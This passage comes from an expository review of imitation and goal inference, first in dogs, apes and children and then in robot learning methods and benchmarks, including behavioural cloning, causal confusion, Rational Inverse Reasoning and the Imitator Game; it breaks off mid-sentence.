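In 2007 Friederike Range, Zsófia Virányi and Ludwig Huber reported something like rational imitation in dogs. Dogs could get food from a box by pulling down a wooden rod, and those that had seen no demonstration usually used their mouths. In the demonstrations, a trained Border collie used her paw. Some dogs watched her do this with a ball in her mouth, which explained why she used her paw, and others watched her do it with her mouth empty. The first group mostly used their mouths, but the second mostly used their paws.

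Only one group in that experiment saw a ball, which might have distracted the dogs from the demonstrator's paw or made them want to grab things with their mouths. Kaminski, Nitzschner and colleagues (2010), in *Do dogs distinguish rational from irrational acts?*, repeated the experiment with an extra group, who saw the ball hanging from the apparatus while the demonstrator collie's mouth was empty. This group should use their paws if dogs reason about the demonstrator's options, but not if the ball distracts them.

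They also added a group that heard the demonstration from behind a curtain, and blindfolded most of the owners so they couldn't influence their dogs. To take part, a dog first had to learn to pull a toy ring with both its mouth and its paw. Of 200 dogs, 98 failed this training and 28 lost interest or were afraid of the apparatus, which left 74.

Kaminski and colleagues didn't reproduce the original result. Seeing a demonstration made no reliable difference to how dogs first got the food, but dogs that had seen a ball used their mouths more. The researchers suggest that the dogs in the 2007 experiment may have been distracted rather than reasoning about the demonstrator's choice.

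The original team replied that the new data didn't support this. Every dog that saw a ball had also seen a demonstration, while most of the dogs that saw no ball had seen none, so the comparison mixed the effects of the ball and the demonstration. When they analysed the counts with ball and demonstration as separate factors, the ball's effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). They also objected that Kaminski's group had read a claim about rationality into their study. Dogs might copy selectively without judging what is rational.

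Their reanalysis weakens the case for distraction, but it doesn't restore the case for selective copying, which still rests on one positive result that another laboratory didn't reproduce. Only 11 dogs saw the hanging ball, and an effect that narrowly misses significance in such a small sample may still be real. The finding that demonstrations made no difference is also less informative than it seems, because it pools two groups of dogs. If dogs copy rationally, one group should have used their paws and the other their mouths, so the two effects could cancel out.

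Kaminski and colleagues also gave dogs a task that required no copying. A woman showed them where food was by stretching out her leg, either because she was holding a heavy book or for no apparent reason. The dogs found the food equally well in both cases. If dogs consider whether an action is rational, the researchers expected them to do better when her hands were occupied, since otherwise the leg movement might be random. But a leg pointing at food is a useful sign either way, so a dog that understood when she could have used a hand might still follow her leg.

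Experiments with dogs that have learned to copy people on command are more promising. When a person mimed jumping over a hurdle where there was none, one such dog ran to a real hurdle some distance away and jumped over it. In another study, trained dogs tended to reproduce the result by their own means when a demonstration had an obvious goal, and copied the action more closely when the goal was unclear. Infants did much the same with the toy mouse and its house. But the trained dogs had learned that copying earns approval. In another experiment, ordinary dogs didn't copy an action such as rolling over after watching a trained dog perform it five times for a reward.

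### Useless steps

Zanna Clay and Tennie compared children and bonobos in 2018. Both groups watched a demonstrator perform actions that visibly did nothing to produce the result. The 77 children, aged 3 to 6, readily copied these actions, but none of the 46 bonobos did. The bonobo group was much larger than the dozen chimpanzees in Horner and Whiten's experiment. Since none of the 46 copied, it's unlikely that even one bonobo in ten would do so under the same conditions.

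Dogs copy useless steps, although less than children do. In an experiment by Huber's group, about 49% of dogs touched at least one coloured dot on a wall, as their owner had done before opening a food container. In another laboratory, 59% used an irrelevant lever by the fourth trial. Dogs have also copied their owners more than strangers, which suggests a social reason for the copying.

Alternatively, dogs may misunderstand how the task works. They are poor at working out physical causes, and a dog might think that touching the dot releases more food. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested this with 81 dogs and a ball in a bucket. Twenty-eight dogs were controls that saw no demonstration. Each of the other 53 watched its owner call its name, crouch on all fours in a low open box, push the lid off the bucket with the owner's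 own nose and show it the ball. The owner then put the ball back and climbed into the box again.

Before this, 25 of the 53 dogs had opened the bucket and stepped into the boxes themselves, so they had a chance to learn that only the bucket produced the ball. This experience was more closely related to when dogs went to the box than to how often. Experienced dogs usually got the ball first and went to the box later, while the others went to the box first. If dogs copied purely from misunderstanding, the experienced dogs should have ignored the box.

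Mackie and Huber infer that dogs who understand the task copy the useless step for a separate, social goal. The order of the steps supports this inference, because a dog that already has the ball gains nothing more from the box, and the ball stays in the room. The experienced dogs had learned that the box was useless, but their owner and the experimenter had also encouraged them to step into it, so they may have learned that their owner liked them to. Obeying the owner would still be a social reason, but a different one from wanting to do as the owner does. The researchers also counted going to the box as copying, whether or not the dog entered it the way the owner had.

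### Who demonstrates, and to whom

The contrast between bonobos and dogs may partly reflect how they were tested. Children overimitate more when the demonstrator belongs to their group, has been kind or speaks their language, and in some experiments when that person stays in the room. A pet dog watching its owner has a close relationship with the demonstrator and a history of pleasing her, and she usually stays in the room. An ape watching a human handle a food box may have none of these. If overimitation is a way of getting along with somebody, apes tested without such a relationship may have had no reason to overimitate.

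This is a good objection to the claim that apes *can't* overimitate, but it's less convincing as an explanation of the whole difference. Children copy useless steps after a demonstrator has left, from videos and even from a glove puppet, so they don't need much of a relationship with the demonstrator to copy. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to compare apes' responses when a mother or close companion performs a useless step with their responses when a stranger does.

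Upbringing complicates the comparison further. Most of the evidence that apes copy selectively comes from human-reared chimpanzees. These chimpanzees have spent years with people who hand them objects and reward them for joining in, so their behaviour shows what apes can learn to do rather than what apes usually do. Children and pet dogs also grow up among people, so a difference between them and mother-reared apes could come from experience as much as from species. Children, dogs and apes also differ in how familiar they are with human demonstrators and how easily they can match a human's movements with their own bodies.

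The strongest claims also rest on small samples. The evidence that apes copy what a person was trying to do comes from three chimpanzees, and the evidence that bonobos don't overimitate comes from 46 bonobos. The larger dog samples are mostly pets whose owners volunteer them for research, and well over half the dogs in the paw experiment dropped out before the test.

Even with these reservations, recognising goals and copying means do seem to be separable. The evidence is better for apes, which respond to what people are trying to do in many different tasks but seldom copy a movement for its own sake. Dogs may do the reverse. They copy steps that don't help them, and the evidence that they attribute goals could reflect learned associations, though nobody has shown that they lack an understanding of goals. The ape evidence is enough to show that an observer can know what a demonstrator wants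 without being inclined to do it the demonstrator's way. Children's readiness to copy odd and useless actions must therefore depend on something besides recognising goals, and the most likely candidate is their interest in the people they copy.

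## How robots select what matters in a demonstration

Because a robot has no interest in the people it copies, its designers have to give it some other basis for selecting which parts of a demonstration to copy. In early systems, designers usually chose these parts themselves. Later methods estimate what matters from repeated demonstrations, or try to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

### Measures fixed by the designer

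Suppose a person picks up a cup and puts it on a saucer 30 cm to the right. The next day the cup starts 10 cm further left, and the saucer is 20 cm further right. The table shows what the robot does under four measures of similarity that a designer might choose.

| What the robot tries to match | What it does the next day |
|---|---|
| The path of the person's hand | It closes its hand on air where the cup used to be |
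| The cup's final position on the table | It puts the cup on the bare table, 20 cm short of the saucer |
| How far the cup moved | It moves the cup 30 cm to the right, which is 30 cm short of the saucer |
| The cup's position relative to the saucer | It puts the cup on the saucer |

All four measures fit the original demonstration perfectly. The last one succeeds because the designer knew that the saucer mattered. If the person had only wanted the cup within reach of a guest at that spot, matching the cup's final position on the table would have been better.

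Designers have also written rules for finding the relevant objects. In 2009 Lee and colleagues used movement as the sign of relevance. Their system watched people move blocks around a desk and gave each block a score that rose while the block moved and then fell at a steady rate. It ignored blocks whose score was below a threshold.

Five volunteers demonstrated each of two tasks five times. The system recovered the correct sequence of actions in 22 of 25 demonstrations of one task and 16 of 25 of the other. In eight of the nine failures on the harder task, a block the volunteer had moved earlier still had a high score, so the system confused it with the block that mattered. Faster decay of the scores would have helped here, but the system might then have forgotten blocks that were still relevant.

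Movement also doesn't reliably identify landmarks, since a saucer can matter without moving. Lee and colleagues let the demonstrator shake an object to mark it as relevant for the rest of the task. This works well if the demonstrator knows the rule.

### What stays the same across demonstrations

A person who puts a cup on a saucer five times will position the cup much more consistently than her elbow, because the elbow's position doesn't matter. In the 2000s Aude Billard, Sylvain Calinon and their colleagues used this idea to let robots estimate what matters from data. The less something varies across demonstrations, the more likely it is to be essential to the task.

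Calinon, Guenter and Billard, in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, studied simple tasks that a person taught to a humanoid robot. They recorded the joint angles, the path of the hand and the hand's position relative to the objects, then compressed these signals and fitted a statistical model to them. They used the model to derive a measure of how good an imitation is, and calculated the movement that scores best given the robot's own body.

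A simplified example shows how the weighting works. Suppose that across the demonstrations the cup's final position has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the height of the elbow one of 20 cm. The robot divides each deviation from the average by the usual spread, squares it and adds up the results:

error = (cup's deviation / 1 cm)² + (elbow's deviation / 20 cm)²

The robot's arm is shorter than the person's, so it can't match both averages. It can put the cup in the right place with its elbow 20 cm too high, for a weighted error of 0 + 1 = 1. Or it can keep its elbow at the average height and put the cup down 5 cm off, for a weighted error of 25 + 0 = 25. It therefore puts the cup in the right place and accepts the higher elbow. If every centimetre counted equally, the two errors would be 400 and 25, and the robot would misplace the cup to keep its elbow at the average height.

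Low variation can also mean that nobody happened to change something. Suppose neither the saucer nor a lamp on the table moved during the demonstrations, so the cup's distance from the lamp varied by only 1 cm too. If somebody then moves the lamp 30 cm away from the saucer, the robot has two equally strict requirements and can't meet both. It minimises the error by placing the cup halfway between the two positions they require, 15 cm from the saucer.

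The demonstrator can fix this by moving the lamp between demonstrations. If the cup's distance from the lamp had varied by 15 cm, the robot would have missed its target by just over a millimetre. But the demonstrator has to think of moving the lamp, and there may be many other things to move.

Chance can cause the same problem when demonstrations are few. Gribovskaya, Khansari and Billard consider five to ten demonstrations bearable for the teacher. Suppose a scene has 20 irrelevant features, each equally likely to take either of two values in each demonstration. The probability that at least one stays the same throughout is 72% with five demonstrations and 4% with ten, but even ten don't help with a feature that never changes, such as the position of a fixed lamp.

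A robot can also make the opposite mistake and ignore something important because it varies. If a demonstrator raises her elbow to clear a jug that stands in a different place each time, the height of her elbow varies a lot but always matters. To notice this, a robot has to describe the elbow's position relative to the jug. In a later version of the method, Calinon had the experimenter list coordinate systems that might be relevant, such as one attached to each object. The robot could learn which of these mattered, but it could not consider any that were missing from the list.

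### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning does without such a list. It trains a system to output the demonstrator's action in each situation, with no model of the goal. The demonstrations are recorded as pairs of a situation s and an action a, and training adjusts the policy π, the rule that links situations to actions, to minimise the average of

−log π(a | s).

In words, the system makes the recorded actions as probable as it can. The method dates back to the 1960s.

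*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025) describes behavioural cloning as simple and effective but very fragile. One wrong action can take the robot into a situation the demonstrations didn't include, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If the chance of an error is 1% at each step, the robot has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without one. A skilled demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

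More demonstrations can reduce this drift, but they are expensive to collect and may not help if the system has learned to respond to the wrong thing.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car. A camera behind the driver records the road and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system trained on these pictures may learn to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but the system treats it as the cause.

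A made-up example shows why training would favour this mistake. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, the driver brakes 50 times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 100 errors, so the rule is 99% accurate. A system that looks for pedestrians has a much harder task and might be right 97% of the time. But when the system that follows the light drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the system doesn't brake and the light stays off.

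Extra information, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, shouldn't hurt a system that only predicts what a human driver will do, because the light and the braking will keep occurring together. But when the system takes over the driving, its own actions determine whether the light comes on, so the light no longer indicates what a good driver would do. A system that never saw the dashboard would have had to learn when to brake from what was happening on the road.

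The car is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their tests on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some of the networks also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When they had to perform the tasks themselves, the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, these networks predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the others did but played worse.

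The researchers had deliberately added the misleading information. They also reprint results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained systems to drive in a realistic video game with or without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
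| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The recent path is useful to a driver, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing. De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence of causal confusion. The symptoms are certainly there, but the comparison doesn't show which information the system relied on, and the number of collisions varied widely.

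### Finding the cause by intervening

You could find out whether the light makes the driver brake by switching it on yourself and watching her. Recordings alone generally can't answer this kind of question, so De Haan and colleagues developed a method in which the system intervenes.

The method begins by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. During training, it hides a random selection of inputs and tells the network which ones are missing. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the method can't try them all. It tries a few and estimates from the results how much each input helps or hurts.

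The system can get those results by acting on one subset at a time and recording the total score for each attempt. Alternatively, it can collect situations in which the subsets would lead to different actions and ask the demonstrator what she would do.

When it used scores, the method identified the correct inputs in both control tasks within tens of attempts. In Pong and one of the other games, it did as well as a comparable system that had never seen the misleading symbol. Asking the demonstrator questions helped in the control tasks but not in the games.

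However, a score measures how well the system is doing, which a demonstration doesn't. Somebody must already have decided what counts as success, so the score gives a robot some information about what the demonstrator wanted. The method also assumes that each input represents one thing. Performance dropped when the researchers mixed the inputs of one task so that each combined information from all of them.

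Later researchers tried to reduce what training requires. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on systems that repeat the demonstrator's previous action. Knowing in advance which information is misleading allows a simpler method, which doesn't require the system to act in its surroundings during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which a task begins. Their method needs neither a score nor further questions to the demonstrator, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards an input that influences the demonstrator. They tested it only on two simple simulated tasks.

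Varying the starting state, like moving the lamp between demonstrations, removes a coincidence that the robot could otherwise mistake for part of the task.

### Robots that infer a goal

A robot that could infer why the driver brakes would not need the light. Some researchers have therefore had robots use the same reasoning as inverse planning to infer the demonstrator's goal, and then pursue that goal in their own way.

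*Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao, 2005) describes a simulated agent that inferred a teacher's goal in a maze of 7 by 7 squares. The agent first explored the maze to learn what its moves did, and learned how to reach each of three possible goals. It then watched the teacher take a detour and stop before reaching any of them. After each step, the agent updated the probability of each goal. It then took a direct route to the most likely one.

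In a second test, the agent had to follow the teacher while watching, and the teacher was hidden for part of the way. The agent weighted the best action for each goal by that goal's probability, so it could set off before the teacher's destination was certain.

Every goal on the agent's list was a single destination, so it treated the detour as noise, as the fixed-goal model did in the tests on adults. Verma and Rao warn that a humanoid robot has so many joints that it would need an extremely large number of trials to learn what its actions do.

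Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015) applied a similar approach to a real robot arm in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*. The team included Andrew Meltzoff, who devised the unfinished-act experiments with toddlers. The robot practised pushing and placing three toy objects, trying each action ten times from each starting position. It then watched a person move an object to the left, to the right or off the table, inferred where the person wanted it, and chose the action most likely to put it there. If that action's estimated chance of success was below 50%, the robot asked for help.

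The robot was bad at placing a toy pear. From its practice trials, Chung and colleagues calculated that if it copied a person who had picked up and placed the pear, it would succeed 22.5% of the time. Choosing its own best action would raise this to 67.5%, and asking for help would raise it to 82.5%, assuming the help always worked. If the person had pushed the pear, copying would have worked as well as choosing, because pushing was the robot's best option.

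Every demonstration in this task succeeded, so in practice the robot was emulating. If a person had placed the pear gently to avoid bruising it, the robot would still have pushed it.

The team also simulated an experiment in which 12-month-olds followed the gaze of an adult wearing a blindfold, unless they had worn a blindfold themselves. Simulated agents that had practised with a blindfold stopped following a blindfolded adult's gaze, while the others continued to follow it. The agents assume that other people work as they do, which helps them interpret gaze but could mislead a robot whose body is very different from a person's.

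### Mixing preferences, emulation and imitation

A robot can also give some weight to the goal, some to the result and some to its own convenience. Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, built a model in 2009 that scores each possible action in three ways:

Q = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I

Q_B is the learner's own preference for actions that take little energy. Q_E measures how well an action reproduces the final state of the demonstration. Q_I measures how well the action fits the intention the learner infers, which may include the means. The three weights, λ, add up to 1, and the learner performs the action with the highest weighted total.

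A woman lights a lamp with her head while her hands are free. The learner finds it easier to use a hand, so Q_B is 1 for the hand and 0 for the head. Both light the lamp, so Q_E is 1 for each. She could have used a hand but didn't, so Q_I is 1 for the head and 0 for the hand. The total score is λ_B + λ_E for the hand and λ_E + λ_I for the head. The learner therefore uses its head if λ_I is larger than λ_B, meaning it gives more weight to doing what she intended than to saving effort. If her hands are occupied, Q_I is no longer higher for the head, so the learner is more likely to use a hand.

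The model reproduced the main pattern in that experiment, the toy-mouse experiment and Horner and Whiten's two-box experiment. For the transparent box, a learner with a low λ_I behaved like the chimpanzees and ignored the useless hole, while one with a high λ_I behaved like the children. For the opaque box, the researchers assumed that the learner didn't know the front hole would work alone, so it used both holes whatever its weights.

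Lopes and colleagues chose the weights themselves and offer no method for setting them. They accept that a higher λ_I for children describes the difference between the species but doesn't explain it. The fit shows that one mechanism with different weights could produce both patterns, so the two species needn't have different mechanisms.

Suppose the learner gives no weight to the result, and its interest in the demonstrator's intention gradually increases. The model predicts that the learner will at first do nothing, then light the lamp by hand, which satisfies part of the intention with little effort, and finally light it with its head. In the middle stage, anyone watching would call it an emulator, although it has no separate interest in the result.

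### Rational Inverse Reasoning

The older goal-inference systems chose from short lists of goals that their designers had written. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) try to remove that restriction in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*. Their robot learns from one to three demonstrations and writes its hypotheses about the demonstrator's intent as computer programs.

A person demonstrates a task by controlling the robot's arm through a virtual-reality headset. The system receives no description of the task. It builds a three-dimensional model of the objects from camera images and tracks how they move. A vision-language model, an AI system that processes both images and text, then generates several programs that could explain the demonstration. One program might find all the utensils in a scene, sort them by size and require the robot to put them in a pot in that order, keeping each one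 upright.

Each program turns a scene into a list of goals, the order in which to achieve them and the conditions to maintain along the way. A planner, which is software that works out movements to meet such requirements, then scores the program. If the demonstration doesn't satisfy the requirements, the system rejects the program. If it does, the score depends, as in inverse planning, on how sensible the person's strategy was compared with others that would have met the requirements. The planner also rates strategies that can be carried out with little effort in many ways above those that depend on one lucky movement.

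The score is also higher for programs that explain details which would otherwise be coincidences. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The planner finds 100 efficient ways of getting the mug onto the coaster, and only five keep it upright. The chance of seeing an upright mug was therefore about 5% if the person cared only about the coaster, and 100% if she also wanted the mug upright. One demonstration favours the stricter program by 20 to 1, and three favour it by 8,000 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the system can learn from a single demonstration, when a method based on variation would have nothing to compare.

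The vision-language model then receives the scores and notes on which requirements failed. It keeps the best programs and repairs or replaces the others, and the planner scores the new set. After several rounds, the system selects the highest-scoring program. In a new scene, it runs this program on the objects it finds there and plans new movements instead of reusing the demonstrator's.

If neither the saucer nor the lamp moves, "put the cup on the saucer" and "put the cup 40 cm from the lamp" predict the same position, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them. The system depends on the vision-language model to propose the saucer, which it is likely to do because people usually put cups on saucers. Such common sense helps a lot in an ordinary kitchen, but it may mislead the robot when somebody wants something unusual.

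### How well it works

Zandonati and colleagues report that, on a real robot arm, the method succeeded in new scenes more often than systems that use a vision-language model and a planner but don't score how rational the demonstration was. The gain was 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three. In a simpler two-dimensional test, success on spatial tasks after three demonstrations was 59% with the scoring and 22% without it.

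The robot tests covered four long sorting and tidying tasks, with new objects, layouts and clutter. People judged that the system had found a program equivalent to the intended one in three of the four tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. By the same judgement, the baselines never found an equivalent program, and they succeeded only when an incomplete program happened to suit the scene. The full system's success rate in new scenes rose from 42% after one demonstration to 57% after three, probably because the extra demonstrations improved details of the programs.

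Without the rationality score, success after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. This drop is 47 points, so the reported gain of 28 presumably refers to a stronger baseline, possibly a version that didn't give the vision-language model the reconstructed scene. That version did better than the one that included the scene. The researchers attribute this to the model fitting its programs too closely to the reconstruction's details when it was given the scene.

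These percentages measure whether the planned behaviour would accomplish the task. The physical robot also missed or dropped objects, and it followed its plan without checking whether each step had worked. It could only pick up, move and place things, so it couldn't have wiped a table or unscrewed a lid. Even with the right program, the planner sometimes failed in crowded scenes.

A larger gap is that the researchers didn't compare their method with behavioural cloning, although they present it as an answer to cloning's need for data. A clone trained from scratch on three demonstrations would probably do badly, but one already trained on many other tasks might not. The results are good evidence that scoring rationality improves a vision-language model's proposals, but they don't show that inferring intent is better than cloning on a large scale.

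### Large policies and human video

Zandonati and colleagues, in a revised paper that cites work from 2026, say that behavioural cloning remains the dominant way of teaching robots to handle objects. They say it typically needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations for each task. Even then, a policy that was nearly perfect in its training scenes can fail when the layout changes, the objects are different or clutter is added. A large policy trained by cloning on many tasks still learns which actions go with which situations, without separately estimating what the demonstrator wanted.

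Videos of people could provide far more examples, but they don't record actions that a robot could copy directly. A video shows a hand lifting a cup, but not the joint forces a robot would need to lift it. Burnwal and colleagues review methods that learn from sequences of states alone. Some use an inverse dynamics model, which estimates what action would lead from one state to the next. Others train the robot to reach the same states as the demonstrator using whatever actions it can perform. The second approach suits a robot that is slower than the demonstrator or built differently, but the robot still faces the correspondence problem.

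Causal confusion can also occur when robots infer what people want. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned a reward function, a rule that expresses what an agent wants as numbers, from people's choices between pairs of movements. Even after a large number of choices, the systems treated features that merely accompanied the preferred movements as the reason people preferred them.

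Larger datasets should help with some of these mistakes more than others. In recordings from hundreds of kitchens, the lamp will be in different places, so a robot is unlikely to conclude that the cup belongs at a fixed distance from it. But recordings from hundreds of cars won't separate braking from the brake light, because the light comes on with the brake in every car.

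## Tests of goal inference in machines

A machine can show that it has inferred a goal by predicting what an agent will do next, as infants seem to in looking-time experiments, or by pursuing the goal itself in a scene where copying the demonstrator's movements would no longer work. The second test is closer to what people want from a household robot, but its results are harder to interpret, because a robot that has inferred the goal correctly can still fail to achieve it, for example by dropping a cup.

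### One set of films for infants and networks

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested prediction by showing the same animations to 11-month-olds and neural networks. The study's Baby Intuitions Benchmark consists of short silent films of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. An observer watches eight films in which an agent behaves consistently, then two possible endings. As in the better looking-time experiments, the unexpected ending looks more like the earlier films than the expected one does.

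| Task | What the agent does at first | Unexpected ending | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Goes to the same one of two objects | The objects swap places and it goes to the other one | Surprised | Not surprised |
| Multi-agent | Goes to the same object wherever it is | The same agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | No reliable difference | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | Goes to the same object wherever it is | It goes to the other object although it could still reach the first | No reliable difference | One network surprised |
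| Efficient agent | Goes round obstacles to an object | The obstacles go or change, but it keeps to its old path | Surprised | Surprised |
| Inefficient agent | Makes the same detours with nothing in the way | It goes on making detours | No reliable difference | Not surprised |
| Instrumental action | Uses a key to remove a barrier round an object | It fetches the key when nothing blocks the object | No reliable difference | Surprised only if the barrier had gone |

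In the main experiment, 58 infants took part in 288 video-call sessions, with one task per session. They looked longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, the two with the most consistent support from earlier research. The other tasks may have confused them for reasons unrelated to goals. For example, the infants had never used anything like the key. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, which may have drawn their attention to that ending.

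Two of the three networks used behavioural cloning to predict the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the film. The researchers trained all three on thousands of films of simpler behaviour in the same kind of grid, such as an agent going to a single object. They measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error in any frame.

The networks differed most clearly from infants in the goal-directed task. When the objects swapped places, infants seemed to expect the agent to go to the same object. One cloning network predicted that it would go to the old location, and the other two networks made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient agent would stay efficient, even more strongly than the infants did.

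Stojnić and colleagues also report that infants, unlike the networks, expect an agent that has been inefficient to become efficient in a new setting. This is less convincing, because infants' looking times in that task didn't differ reliably. The claim depends on finding no reliable difference between their responses to the inefficient and efficient agents, and a sample of this size could easily have missed one.

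The researchers also compared the infants' overall pattern of responses with each network's. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised matched the infants more closely (an error of 0.143) than any network did (0.297 to 0.492). This is a poor result for the networks, but the hypothetical observer did well partly because the infants responded similarly to both endings in most tasks. The infants had also spent 11 months watching people, while the networks had seen only the grid.

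### After the 2023 networks

These results come from three networks with a 2018 design, so they don't show what machines can do now. Researchers have since built other systems for the benchmark, including hierarchical Bayesian models and models that represent a scene as a graph of objects and relations. Inverse planning seemed promising for these tasks in 2023, but it requires labels that films don't include, identifying which shapes are agents, objects and obstacles.

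Vision-language models learn from huge amounts of text as well as images. You could show one a film and ask what the agent wants, but the answer would be hard to interpret, because the model's training text may well include descriptions of the infant experiments that inspired the film. Using new scenes would help, and so would asking the model to predict something that depends on the agent's goal. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, the robot did much worse without the planner's scores, which is some reason for caution about relying on a vision-language model alone.

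### The Imitator Game

A machine that can predict where a shape will go may still be unable to act on the goal. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot can watch a video of a person doing a task and then, in its own scene, do what the person was trying to do.

The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how closely the robot's scene matches the video. Suppose the video shows a person filling a cup from a teapot. At level 0, the robot has the same teapot and cup in the same places, so copying the movement would work. At level 1, the cup is on the other side of the table. At level 2, the robot has a glass teapot and a mug with a handle. At level 3, it has no teapot, but it can fill the cup from a water tap. Nobody tells the robot which level it is on, so it has to work out how much of the demonstration it can still copy.

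The accompanying dataset pairs human videos with recordings of a robot doing the corresponding task. It contains more than 20,000 pairs, about 11,700 with a real robot and 10,000 with a simulated one. They cover more than 50 tasks from homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 15 versions. Four were large models that take instructions in words, so the researchers gave them a detailed written description of the human video. Two others learned skills common to human and robot videos. The other three predicted movements from the robot's camera images and a summary of the human video, which came from one of three vision networks. In every model, the researchers trained only the part that generates movements and left the parts that process images or language unchanged.

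They trained each version on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task, then tested it on five tasks from the training set and five new ones. In simulation, software checked whether the robot had reached the required state. Four of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot, and ten volunteers judged the recordings without knowing which model was used or how many tasks it had been trained on.

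The table shows average success rates, in per cent. The models in the ten-demonstration column trained on the dataset and then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task.

| Level | Robot's scene | Familiar tasks, real robot | New tasks after ten demonstrations, real robot | New tasks without them, real robot | Familiar tasks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same objects, same places | 54 | 42 | 21 | 62 |
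| 1 | Same objects, new places | 55 | 42 | 21 | 57 |
| 2 | Different objects of the same kind | 54 | 39 | 17 | 48 |
| 3 | A different kind of object for the same purpose | 39 | 29 | 22 | 63 |

### Is the fourth level harder?

The real robot succeeded about equally often at the first three levels but less often at the fourth, both on familiar tasks and on new tasks after ten demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues call this drop a collapse and conclude that using a different object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier to imitating intent.

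"Collapse" is a strong word for a fall from 39% to 29%. About two-thirds of the fall came from one model, XSkill, which learns skills shared by people and robots. Its success rate fell from 56% to 29%. The other three models changed much less, and with only 75 trials per model at each level, their drops could be chance. On familiar tasks, however, XSkill fell only from 63% to 57%, while the others fell from about 51% to 33% on average. So the fourth level seems harder on the real robot, but not consistently for the same models.

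The other columns fit the conclusion less well. When the real robot tried new tasks without any demonstrations on a robot, it did as well at the fourth level as at the first. The robot depends most on the human video in this condition, so a problem with inferring the purpose should have shown up here. But the robot failed about four times out of five at every level, possibly for other reasons, and this may have hidden the problem.

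In simulation, the third level was the hardest. The researchers had also changed which arm the robot needed to use at that level, to stop it from reusing a learned movement. At the fourth level, the robot could often handle the substitute objects much like the originals. A physical substitute differs in weight and shape and needs a different grip, which makes the fourth level harder for the robot's hands as well as for inference.

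### What ten demonstrations add

In simulation, no version exceeded 13% zero-shot success (success on a new task without any training on it), averaged over the three training sets. The real robot did somewhat better with models that used the video directly. XSkill's success rate rose from 24% after training on 15 tasks to 33% after 45. But π0.5, a large model that received the written description, stayed at about 4% regardless of the number of training tasks.

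Ten demonstrations made a large difference. Averaging the reported results for all 15 versions in simulation gives the following success rates on new tasks:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| The dataset, but none of the new tasks | 6% |
| Ten demonstrations of each new task, without the dataset | 35% |
| The dataset, then ten demonstrations of each new task | 51% |

Much of the improvement therefore came from the ten demonstrations themselves. Earlier training on the dataset added 16 points on average, although it made three of the 15 versions worse. Increasing the number of tasks in that training from 15 to 45 improved 14 of the 15 versions. On the real robot, XSkill succeeded in 29% of trials with the earlier training alone, 28% with the ten demonstrations alone, and 49% with both.

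The recordings showed a robot doing the task and included its joint movements. The robot being tested apparently received ten for each level. At the fourth level, the recordings would have shown it what to do with the substitute object. A robot that has seen how to fill the cup from the tap doesn't have to infer that the tap will work, so its remaining failures at that level are weak evidence that it has not understood the purpose.

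### RoboDemo on the same tasks

*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on the simulated part of the Imitator Game. Its system has two memories. One stores a reference video before the robot starts moving and then stays fixed. The other records what the robot sees and does during the attempt. To choose a movement, the system consults the reference video first and then adjusts for the robot's progress. If a spoon slips, for example, the record of the slip doesn't overwrite the procedure from the video.

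After training on 15, 30 and 45 tasks, RoboDemo succeeded on the five familiar tasks in 89.5%, 94.0% and 88.5% of trials, an average of 90.7%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. It did no worse at the fourth level, but the earlier models didn't do worse there in simulation either. In a separate test, the researchers trained and tested it on all 50 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 84.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% for the better of two earlier models.

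For every task it trained on, RoboDemo had 50 robot demonstrations at each level, including the fourth. It had therefore practised with the substitute objects it met in the test. On the five new tasks, with a human video but no robot demonstrations, the results were very different:

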